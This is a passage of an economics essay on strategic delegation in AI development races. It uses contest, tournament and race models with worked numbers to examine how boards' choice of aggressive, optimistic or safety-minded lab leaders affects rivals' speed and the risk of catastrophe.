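Suppose each delegate in the contest for 900 will receive a third of the prize for winning. Each then acts as if the prize were 300 and puts in 75 units of effort, instead of the 225 an owner would put in. Each owner has an even chance of keeping 600, so expects 300, compared with 225 if both owners competed in person. But an owner who competed in person against such a delegate would expect about 506. Both owners are better off if both delegate than if neither does, but each is tempted to compete in person. Kräkel and Sliwka point to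 the same reversed prisoner's dilemma in a model by Wärneryd (2000), where the players choose the delegates' pay.

The head of an AI lab mostly commits the company's money, computing power and staff, so Kräkel and Sliwka's version seems to fit labs better. It implies that strategic appointments raise spending unless there are only two contestants. The lawyer's case would matter more if a lab's pace depended mainly on the leader's own effort.

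In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins, and everyone pays their own bid. When two identical buyers bid for themselves, their bids add up, on average, to the full value of the prize. *Delegation in first-price all-pay auctions* (Konrad, Peters and Wärneryd, 2004) found that both buyers gain by delegating the bidding to agents whose incentives differ from their own. Even identical buyers give their agents different contracts. The agent with less to gain from winning bids less, so the other doesn't have to bid as high.

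### Tournaments in which identical owners choose opposite managers

A tournament in economics is a contest where each side's performance is its effort plus some luck, and the better performance wins. Extra effort is most valuable when the two sides are close, because it is then most likely to decide the outcome. Kräkel's *Delegation and Strategic Compensation in Tournaments* (2000) and *Strategic delegation in oligopolistic tournaments* (2005) model two owners who each tie their manager's pay to profit and sales before the managers compete in such a tournament. In a symmetric equilibrium, both managers are faithful. Other equilibria can exist in which one owner rewards sales and the other penalises them, even though the firms start out identical.

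For example, suppose the winner gets 150 and the loser nothing, an effort of e costs 50e², and luck adds a random amount between −1 and 1 to each side's performance, with every value equally likely. One equilibrium has α = 0.75 for the aggressive manager and α = 1.5 for the restrained one.

| | Effort | Chance of winning | Owner's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two faithful managers | 0.75 each | 50% each | 46.9 each |
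| Aggressive manager | 0.8 | 68% | 70 |
| Restrained manager | 0.4 | 32% | 40 |

The owner of the restrained manager would prefer that both managers be faithful. But switching back to a faithful manager while the rival keeps its aggressive one would earn that owner only 37. Restraint is the best reply because a leading manager eases off when the pursuer falls further behind and speeds up when the pursuer gets closer. Kräkel adds that when the prize is large enough, even this owner earns more than if both managers were faithful.

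Two similar AI labs may appoint very different leaders even if their owners have the same aims and the same view of the race. Which owner chooses the aggressive leader may depend only on who appoints first.

### Managers who think they are already ahead

The leaders discussed so far differ in what they want, but leaders can also differ in what they believe. In *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers* (Englmaier, 2010), two firms make the same product and compete on price, so the firm with the lower unit cost takes the whole market and earns the cost difference. Before they compete, each firm can lower its unit cost through R&D, though the result also depends on luck. An R&D effort of θ costs the firm ½θ².

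Each manager receives a benefit B from winning. An overoptimistic manager believes the firm has a head start of k, although the true head start is zero, and expects the rival's manager to agree. In the equilibrium the manager imagines, both sides put in the same effort and the firm stays ahead by k. The manager then chooses

θ = h(k) × B,

where h(k) is the density of the difference in luck at k. It measures how much a little extra effort changes the perceived chance of winning. This density is highest at zero, so a manager who expects a close race works hardest, and one who expects to win comfortably spends less.

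Profits depend on the difference in costs, so when both firms do more R&D, both spend more and neither gains an advantage. In a symmetric equilibrium, the owner's best θ is ½, whatever the size of B. A realistic manager who is eager to win may choose a much higher θ. Englmaier concludes that both owners hire overoptimists, with k just large enough that h(k) × B = ½.

How optimistic the manager should be depends on how much luck is involved. Suppose B = 4 and luck changes each firm's cost by an amount between −e and e, with every value equally likely. The best k is then 2e − e²/2.

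| Size of luck (e) | A realistic manager's R&D | R&D the owner wants | Best perceived head start (k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

At e = 4, luck matters so much that even a realistic manager spends only what the owner wants. As luck becomes less important, managers work harder, and owners need them to be more optimistic to restrain them. Beyond a certain point, the best head start shrinks again, because even a modest lead looks decisive when luck is small. Englmaier therefore predicts that the most overoptimistic managers will be in industries with moderately risky R&D. Relative to the size of luck, though, the best head start in this example keeps growing as luck becomes less important.

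The model offers a board limited guidance. Englmaier presents the appointment as a commitment, but the rival manager's effort, h(k₂) × B, does not depend on the first manager's optimism. The owner would therefore want the same manager even if the rival never heard of the appointment. Optimism benefits the owner by correcting a manager's excessive eagerness to win, not by changing the rival's behaviour.

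In the model, the owner also has no clear reason to prefer optimists to pessimists. The density is symmetric, so a manager who believes the firm is behind by k spends as much as one who believes it is ahead by k. Englmaier rules out pessimists with a second-order condition, but the owner's profit depends only on what the manager spends, so both types should be worth the same to the owner.

### Confidence that makes a leader work harder

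A lab leader can be confident about the lab's lead or about the value of its work. Believing that the lab is a year ahead makes extra effort seem less necessary, while believing that each hour of work counts double can make extra effort seem more worthwhile. Ritz's overoptimistic manager has the second kind of confidence, since overestimating demand makes each extra unit look more profitable.

In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto review several models in which confidence and effort reinforce each other. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2022) found that in Tullock contests with equally overconfident players, more overconfidence raises effort when overconfidence is low relative to the number of players and lowers effort when it is high. In a later model with two players who differ in confidence, they found that a player with moderate confidence works harder than the rival, while one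 with very low or very high confidence works less than the rival.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto's own model has no such reinforcement. As in Englmaier's, overconfident players believe they have a head start that they don't have, and if nothing else changes, this reduces their effort. But each player first chooses between a risky and a safe strategy, such as a radical or an incremental line of research. (Risk here means a wide spread of results, not danger to others.) Realistic players both choose the risky strategy, because they can put in less effort when luck matters more. Players who believe they are well ahead choose the safe one, to avoid losing their lead through bad luck. Luck then matters less, so extra effort has a larger effect on the chance of winning.

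Suppose the difference in luck follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 if both play risky and 1 if both play safe. A realistic player in the risky contest expects a little extra effort to raise the chance of winning at a rate of 0.20 per unit. A player in the safe contest who imagines a lead of 1 expects a rate of 0.24 and so works harder. If the imagined lead is 1.5, the expected rate drops to 0.13 and the player works less than the realist. Overconfidence can therefore increase effort, but only if it is strong enough to change the strategy from risky to safe and not so strong that winning seems almost certain.

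### What an "aggressive" leader might be like

A board that wants to change a lab's speed has to look for a particular trait in a leader, because several traits commonly called aggressive have different effects in the models.

| The leader... | Effect on the lab's effort in a contest |
| --- | --- |
| values the prize highly | Raises it |
| believes the lab is already ahead | Lowers it, unless the leader also switches to a safer strategy |
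| believes the lab's work is unusually productive | Can raise it, but may lower it if the belief is extreme |
| dislikes the rival | Raises it, as a larger prize would |
| discounts danger | None, until a disaster is possible |

Ambition and dislike of the rival are hard to tell apart in a contest between two labs. If a leader values winning at 900 and a rival's victory feels like a loss of 300, winning is worth 1,200 more than losing. The leader therefore spends 294, the same as the leader in the earlier example who valued the prize alone at 1,200. With several rivals, a leader who resents only one of them has less reason to speed up than a leader who resents them all, because part of any extra effort lowers the chances of labs the leader doesn't mind losing to.

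These traits can also have opposing effects in the same person. A founder may care a great deal about being first and also be certain that nobody else is close. The ambition pushes the lab to go faster, while the certainty gives it a reason to slow down. A board that hires such a founder to intimidate rivals could therefore get a slower lab than it expected. If competitors later appear to catch up, the founder may become less certain but stay just as ambitious, and then race much harder. Discounting danger has no effect in these contests, because a lab can lose only the prize and the money it has spent.

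## When racing endangers everyone

When a race can end in disaster, a leader's attitude to danger starts to affect what the lab does. Each lab then has reason to respond to a rival's speed both because a faster rival is harder to beat and because its speed changes the danger both labs face.

### Race models without owners

No published model of an AI race appears to include an appointment stage. The nearest work, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), studies people who hand decisions to machines, such as passengers whose self-driving cars choose between the same two roads. The paper notes the resemblance to strategic delegation but does not cover how people respond to each other's choice of machine, which is the part that matters here. It does show that even if every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and plays perfectly, the only equilibrium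 can be very bad for the principals. This result also applies to labs, so two boards with faithful leaders can still end up in a disastrous race.

The two examples below add an appointment stage to simple race models. Their numbers are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic short. As before, everyone knows the leaders' aims in advance. Owners also keep the leaders they chose, even if they later want to replace them.

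### Example A: only the winner can cause a disaster

The first example uses the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the team's enmity.

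In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is fairly realistic, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. If one of n equally cautious teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ.
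- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and it now runs an extra risk of ε when it does. This costs it ε/n.

The two balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

Suppose there are two labs, μ is 1 and both owners have an enmity of 1, so a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Faithful leaders then choose a safety of 0.5. A disaster happens half the time, and each owner's payoff is 0.25, the chance that its lab wins without a disaster.

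If one owner appoints a leader who always chooses full safety, that lab wins only when its capability exceeds the rival's by more than the safety the rival has given up. A rival with safety s therefore wins with probability 1 − s²/2, and its owner gets s × (1 − s²/2). The rival's faithful leader maximises this by choosing s = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The rival then wins two-thirds of the time, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The cautious leader's owner gets 0.33 instead of 0.25, and the rival's owner gets 0.54.

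If the rival had stayed at 0.5, the cautious lab would have won one time in eight, and its owner's payoff would have halved to 0.125. A racing-prone leader has the opposite effect. If the owner appoints someone who chooses a safety level of 0.25, the rival cuts its own to 0.42, the risk of disaster rises to 69%, and the owner's payoff falls to 0.16.

An owner who appoints the cautious leader gains much less from it than the rival's owner does, as in the price game, so each owner would like the other to make that appointment. If both do, both labs choose full safety and each owner gets 0.5, but either owner could then get 0.54 by switching back to a faithful leader.

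A leader whose caution depends on the rival's avoids this problem. For example, a leader with an enmity of 0.5 minds losing half as much as the owner does. This leader chooses full safety if the rival does, but if the rival cuts its safety to a, the leader cuts its own to (1 + 2a)/3.

| Owner's payoff, rival owner's payoff | Rival's leader is faithful | Rival's leader always takes full safety | Rival's leader has enmity 0.5 |
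| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Faithful leader** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.31 |
| **Leader who always takes full safety** | 0.33, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| **Leader with enmity 0.5** | 0.31, 0.41 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

If both owners appoint leaders with an enmity of 0.5, both labs choose full safety, each owner gets 0.5, and neither can do better by appointing a different leader. An owner who switched to a faithful leader would get only 0.41, because the other lab would become less careful too.

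This equilibrium is fragile, though. While both labs take full safety, a leader with an enmity of 0.5 behaves like an unconditionally cautious one, so an owner loses nothing by replacing the first with the second. But once a lab has done so, its rival can exploit the new leader's caution by returning to a faithful leader. A lab whose leader has an enmity of 0.4 can also be exploited to some extent. That leader stays at full safety as long as the rival's safety is at least 0.91, so the rival's owner can get 0.53 by appointing someone who cuts safety to exactly that level.

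The table also includes an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one leader always chooses full safety and the other is faithful. The cautious leader's owner gets the smaller payoff but would do worse with a faithful leader. As in the tournaments of the last section, owners with identical aims may appoint quite different leaders.

More labs make full safety harder to reach. With five labs, the formula requires leaders with an enmity of at most 0.2. The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about capability. With two faithful leaders, the risk is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 67% when each team knows only its own capability, and is also 67% when every team knows everyone's. If both leaders have an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Some risk remains because a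 lab that finds itself only slightly ahead still has a strong reason to cut corners.

A later model, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), qualifies the finding that information is dangerous. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. In that model, a race with public information is less risky than one with private information, unless small leads in performance strongly affect who wins.

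### Example B: danger depends on everyone's speed

In the second example, the danger comes from how fast both labs go in total, whoever is ahead. If the labs' speeds are x₁ and x₂, the first owner's payoff is

x₁ − x₁²/2 − (x₁ + x₂)²/2,

and the second owner's is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The first term is what speed earns, the second is what it costs the lab, and the third is the danger, which each owner bears in full. Doubling the total speed quadruples the danger.

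A faithful leader's best response is x₁ = (1 − x₂)/2, so each lab slows down when the other speeds up. Two faithful leaders each choose a speed of 1/3. If only one owner delegates strategically, the best choice is a leader who values the rewards of speed 1.4 times as much as the owner does. That leader goes at 0.6 and the rival slows to 0.2. If both owners delegate strategically, each appoints a leader who values those rewards 1.5 times as much, and both labs go at 0.5.

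| Leaders | Speeds | Owners' payoffs | Danger term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both faithful | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.056, 0.056 | 0.22 |
| One racing-prone, one faithful | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.10, −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Both racing-prone | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.125, −0.125 | 0.50 |
| One restrained, one faithful | 0.20, 0.40 | 0, 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Both restrained | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.08 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the output game, but the outcome is worse. Strategic appointments more than double the danger and leave both owners with negative payoffs.

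If an owner goes back to a faithful leader while the rival keeps a racing-prone one, the owner's payoff falls from −0.125 to −0.19, because the rival speeds up to 0.67. Closing the lab is even worse. The rival would then go at 0.75, and the owner would get −0.28, because the danger also affects those who have left the race.

Both owners would be best off if both leaders went at a speed of 0.2. But if only one owner appoints such a restrained leader, that owner gets 0 instead of 0.056, because the rival responds to the reduced danger by going faster.

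### Why the answers differ

In the first example, a cautious lab makes its rival more careful because only the winner can cause a disaster. When one lab slows down, the other becomes more likely to win. Any safety shortcuts it takes are then more likely to cause a disaster, and it has less need to take them.

In the second example, when one lab slows down, the other lab's leader speeds up, even though that leader fears the danger as much as the owner does. Danger rises at an increasing rate with the labs' total speed, so each extra bit of speed adds less danger when the first lab is slower.

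The result depends on how the shared danger grows with the labs' total speed. If the danger in the second example were proportional to total speed, one lab's speed would not change the other's best choice, and each owner would want a faithful leader. If the danger levelled off at high speeds, the response would reverse. A leader who thought the rival had already made disaster nearly certain would see little extra harm in speeding up, but if the rival slowed down, the leader's own restraint would be worth more. So both owners would want safety-minded leaders.

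A board therefore needs to judge both how likely a disaster is and whether a rival's extra speed makes its own lab's next step more dangerous or merely more urgent. Experts who agree about the overall risk could easily disagree about the second question.

### The size of the prize and the number of labs

Gan treats danger as a chance that every lab loses everything. Each lab's research adds to the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, and what a lab would otherwise earn is multiplied by the chance of survival. The danger from a little more research therefore reduces a lab's expected earnings by the same fraction whatever its rivals do. This gives every lab a reason to slow down but does not affect how one lab responds to another, which depends only on the contest for the prize.

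That response depends on the number of labs, N, and on the ratio of the prize to what each lab is worth without it. Starting from equal speeds, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if this ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. With two labs, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down too and, by the sign rule, each owner would want a safety-minded leader. The threshold is 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five. With five labs and a ratio of 3, which is below the threshold, each owner would want a racing-prone leader.

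When one of two equal labs falls back, the other becomes the favourite and gains less from further effort. If there are five equal labs and one falls back, the other four each still have a low chance of winning, but winning is now a little easier.

Gan's main case has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so the rivals do not respond to a small change, but they do respond to a large one. If one lab cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the share that would be best for the labs jointly, its rivals cut theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. But putting these figures into Gan's payoff formula shows that the restrained lab's owner loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's owner gets about twice as much. A board that wanted only returns would not appoint a leader who would make this cut, even though the appointment would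 make everyone safer.

Gan also considers labs that publish every finding immediately, so that they all advance together. Each lab then bears the full danger that its research adds. Appointing a racing-prone leader would be pointless, because the other labs would cut their research by as much as that leader's lab increased its own, as long as they had enough left to cut.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk of disaster. Each firm expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. As Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris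 (2026), the authors' policy school, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. The owners with racing-prone leaders in the second example are in the same position.

Their model resembles the first example in how rivals respond to restraint. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices, mergers and the entry of a cautious public project among the policies that can help in some environments. Appointing a safety-minded leader could serve as a commitment device if rivals find it convincing.

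### When the most reckless lab sets the danger

One cautious appointment may achieve little if the danger depends on the least careful lab. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the technology causes a catastrophe if anyone develops it beyond some unknown limit. Each player chooses how far to go. If anyone passes the limit, everyone suffers. Otherwise, players who went further are more likely to win.

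A player who holds back while another goes further gives up part of the prize without making anyone safer. So in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, all players go equally far. The most reckless player, the one who values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe, determines how far that can be.

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of catastrophe rises linearly as the labs push their technology further. Suppose there are two labs, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of winning, and the odds of winning depend on the cube of each lab's technological strength. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is then 6.7%.

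| How much each leader values winning | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 6.7% |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 6.7% |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 3.5% |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 12% |

If only one lab appoints a leader who cares half as much about winning, nothing changes, because that leader still matches the rival. A leader who cares twice as much nearly doubles the danger, because the rival keeps up. Neither appointment benefits the lab's owner. In this model, owners gain from safety-minded leaders only if both appoint them, so either board can stop the other's caution from having any effect. Both labs going as far as possible is also always an equilibrium, since neither can reduce the risk by holding back alone.

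Polborn finds that danger is greatest with two competitors, provided the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. With five labs in the example above, the chance of catastrophe is about 4.5%, because each lab is less likely to win and so gains less from going a little further. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Polborn's main model, caution uses no resources, and another lab adds no danger unless it goes further than the rest. In Gan's model, each lab considers only its own share of the danger, which shrinks as more labs join.

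This disagreement also matters for the choice of leader. If each lab adds to the total danger, a board can reduce it by appointing a cautious leader. But if the danger depends on the most reckless lab, appointing a cautious leader does little until every reckless rival has changed its leader too.

### When racing and restraint are both stable

The examples so far treat speed as a single choice, but labs watch each other and adjust over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speeds at any moment, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might represent progress in making AI systems reliable, advances at a steady speed g. A disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

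Racing means going flat out forever. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the safety threshold once both firms have reached it. Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is, a quantity that Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number, the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
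| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Starting from the threshold, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm per unit of its initial profit, while racing is worth only 0.345. Both firms prefer pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

An appointment could change which equilibrium the firms reach. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, and one board appoints a leader who judges it to be 1.1. That leader would no longer race at full speed against a rival that always does, since even a short pause would seem worth the lost ground, so the racing equilibrium breaks down. A slightly more fearful leader could therefore benefit an owner considerably, even if the owner shares none of the extra fear. Fudenberg and Koh solve only the case where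 both firms judge the danger alike, so it's not certain that the firms would end up pacing.

In the same example, appointing a racing-prone leader would be a mistake. A leader who thinks the hazard is only 0.4 prefers racing to permanent pacing, so the owner loses the better outcome. But if the true hazard is below the lower cutoff, racing is worth more to both owners, and they have no strategic reason to appoint a cautious leader.

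When the hazard is below the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing through a threat. Each paces as long as the other does, but both race forever if either stops pacing. As in the first example, an unconditionally cautious leader would weaken this arrangement, because a rival could speed up without facing a response. Above the upper cutoff, the danger alone gives a firm enough reason to pace, even against a rival that would never retaliate.

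### Hidden capabilities

A threat to respond works only if labs notice when a rival speeds up. AI companies often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens if a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time and produce profits and danger only when the firm deploys them.

A firm that starts racing in secret can then build a lead before its rival reacts. If the delay lasts L, the lead will be (1 − g) × L by the time the rival finds out, and racing in return doesn't remove it. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the same values for α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest delay that still allows pacing is as follows. (Time is in units in which a racing firm adds one unit of capability.)

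| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay that allows pacing |
| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The more dangerous racing is, the more secrecy the firms can tolerate, because a secret lead is worth less when it is likely to end in disaster. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

Appointing a leader who will match a rival's restraint is less useful when much of the rival's progress is secret, because the leader may learn of that progress too late to respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators such as the research group METR follow their work from within.

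### A reputation for never stopping

In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop permanently. Only further development is dangerous, and each firm keeps earning profits from the technology it has already built. To decide whether to continue, a firm compares how fast its profits would grow with the rate at which disaster might strike. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology never goes beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. This is because any firm that stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too.

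If one firm stops earlier, the other has less reason to continue, because additional progress is worth less when its rival is further behind. But the remaining firm never stops before the point a monopolist would choose. An owner who appoints a very cautious leader can therefore make the race end sooner, but not before that point, and its lab stays behind permanently.

The model also allows each firm to suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh examine this in a setting where each firm would always prefer to stop if the other did. They find three possibilities:

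- If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.
- If trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.
- If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

This is a serious objection to appointing a leader known for never backing down. In the second example, that reputation made the rival slow down, but here it gives the rival a reason to keep going, because stopping first achieves nothing against an opponent who won't stop. The reputation does harm even if it's false, because a leader who would gladly stop may never get the chance if the rival believes the reputation.

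Faster detection doesn't always help, either. When firms can quickly see whether a rival has stopped, each is more tempted to wait for the other to go first. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can remove the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. That equilibrium returns only once detection is fast enough.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion about the race between states. It assumes that coming second means certain ruin, so a state prefers a slim chance of surviving as the first mover. A greater risk of catastrophe therefore widens the range of conditions in which states deploy the technology despite an expected loss. A safety-minded leader would presumably gain nothing by holding back, since the rival would go ahead anyway. In that model, a large enough commitment to share the winner's prize removes the pressure to race.

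### Enmity and the capable laggard

The right appointment may also depend on whether a lab is ahead or behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models a race between two states whose knowledge grows by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version that it understands less well. Deploying the more powerful version improves a state's odds of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

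The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to win even by taking risks. The race is then safer than if the two were level. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes risks, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck may not risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but those slightly behind know they can win only by cutting corners.

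In the model, higher enmity never reduces the danger, but the effect of appointing a leader who resents the rival depends on the lab's position. If the lab is too far behind to catch up, the appointment may make no difference. If it is within reach of the front-runner, it may gamble when it would otherwise have waited. The front-runner may then take greater risks too, partly to finish before the laggard does something reckless, so the appointment would have increased the danger and made the laggard's opponent faster.

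Safety research that makes a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer can increase the total danger in this model, because it can encourage a player to deploy that version instead of a milder one. This is more likely when enmity is low, because players who hate each other would have deployed the powerful version anyway.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that position matters. In the experiment, participants' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once the analysis accounted for their position and how the race had gone so far. A board that chooses a leader for a cautious attitude to risk may therefore learn little about what that person will do when the lab falls behind.

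## Whether rivals can see the appointment and trust it to last

In both examples, the rival knew exactly what kind of leader it faced, and the owner kept that leader even when it would have gained by replacing them. Real boards can't easily guarantee either condition. Competitors can see a new chief executive's name and career, but not their private aims or the terms they agreed with the board. The board can also usually overrule or dismiss the leader it appointed.

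### When the appointment is secret

In Example B, where danger depends on total speed, an owner gains by appointing a racing-prone leader who runs at a speed of 0.6, because the rival slows from 0.33 to 0.2. If the rival never learns of the appointment, it stays at 0.33, and the owner's payoff falls from 0.056 to −0.016.

The rival can't assume that the owner has made such an appointment, either. If it did and slowed to 0.2, the owner would do better with a leader who goes at 0.4, so a rival that understands this won't slow to 0.2. The only belief that turns out to be correct is that both owners have appointed faithful leaders, so secret appointments leave the race unchanged.

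Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, gives a general argument that a hidden contract adds no new Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary agency problems, and if owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, point out that this casts doubt on much of the applied work on delegation, because outsiders can't see most real contracts.

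But Katz thought his conditions would usually fail. An owner may have to distort a manager's pay for ordinary reasons, such as sharing risk or rewarding effort that nobody can measure, and the distortion can commit the manager as a side effect. Suppose a lab can attract a leader only by offering shares that pay off if it grows extremely fast. Rivals who know this can predict how strongly the leader will favor growth without seeing the contract.

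Koçkesen and Ok studied a case in which the rival sees that the owner has hired someone but not on what terms. A proposer makes a low or a high offer. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, the high offer reverses these amounts, and a rejected offer leaves both with nothing. A responder who plays without an agent accepts the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing. The responder can instead hire an agent on a tough or a weak contract. The tough contract pays the agent for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, while the weak contract pays the agent for accepting either.

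If the proposer sees a tough contract, they make a high offer. If they see only that the responder has hired an agent, a high offer makes sense when the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough. There are therefore two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would assume that any agent was weak. In the other, the responder hires an agent who is probably or certainly tough, and the proposer makes a high offer.

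Koçkesen and Ok find the first kind unconvincing. Paying for a weak agent would waste money, so a proposer who unexpectedly meets an agent should infer that the agent is tough. They show that if proposers reason this way, delegation is the only outcome in a broad class of games where players move in turn, provided hiring is cheap enough and only one side can hire an agent.

The inference is harder to draw about a lab, because a lab needs a leader whether or not its board has a strategic motive. Rivals could infer more if the board passed over an obvious internal candidate for an expensive outsider. The argument also requires the original game to have another Nash equilibrium that is better for the owner. Example B has only one equilibrium, so a rival can't draw the inference there. It might be possible in a race where flat-out racing and mutual restraint are both stable.

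*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which unseen delegation benefits the owner. The benefit depends on whether the owner gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the rival is to observe the arrangement. Repetition seems the most relevant to AI labs. A competitor may know little about a leader at the first product release and a good deal by the fifth, although hidden internal models limit what it can learn.

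In the earlier contest between a favourite and an underdog, secrecy helps the underdog and hurts the favourite. When appointments are visible, the favourite's owner chooses an ambitious leader and the underdog's owner a restrained one. If neither owner can see the other's choice, both go back to faithful leaders. The favourite's owner then earns 54 instead of 83, and the underdog's owner 16 instead of 8. *Contests with Bilateral Delegation* (Baik and Kim, 2014) reports a similar narrowing for hired delegates who supply their own effort, with the two delegates' contingent pay differing less when the contracts are hidden.

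Kang (2024), in *Endogenous Information Disclosure in Contests with Delegation*, found that when two owners can choose whether to reveal their contracts and value the prize equally or nearly so, one discloses its contract and the other keeps its own secret. So if a lab doesn't disclose its leader's terms, they may still be unusual.

### When rivals see it imperfectly

Most appointments are somewhere between public and secret. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in what rivals observe can eliminate the first mover's advantage, so a commitment that they observe with 99% accuracy could lose all of its strategic value.

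The game that Huck and Müller (1998) built to test this result in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* shows why. The first mover chooses whether to commit, and the second mover gives way or resists. Payoffs are in German marks, with the first mover's listed first.

| | Second mover gives way | Second mover resists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First mover commits** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **First mover does not commit** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

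With perfect observation, the first mover commits, the second gives way, and the first earns 4.80. Suppose instead that the second mover's information is wrong 1% of the time. If the second mover is sure that the first will commit, it treats any report to the contrary as an error and gives way regardless. The first mover can then earn 6.40 by not committing, so the second can't be sure of the commitment after all. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which the first mover doesn't commit, the second resists, and the first earns 3.20.

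van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of this game, with 1% noise, the first mover commits 99% of the time. The second mover always gives way after a report of commitment and does so about half the time after a report of none. The first mover expects 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Even with 10% noise, the expected payoff is 4.60.

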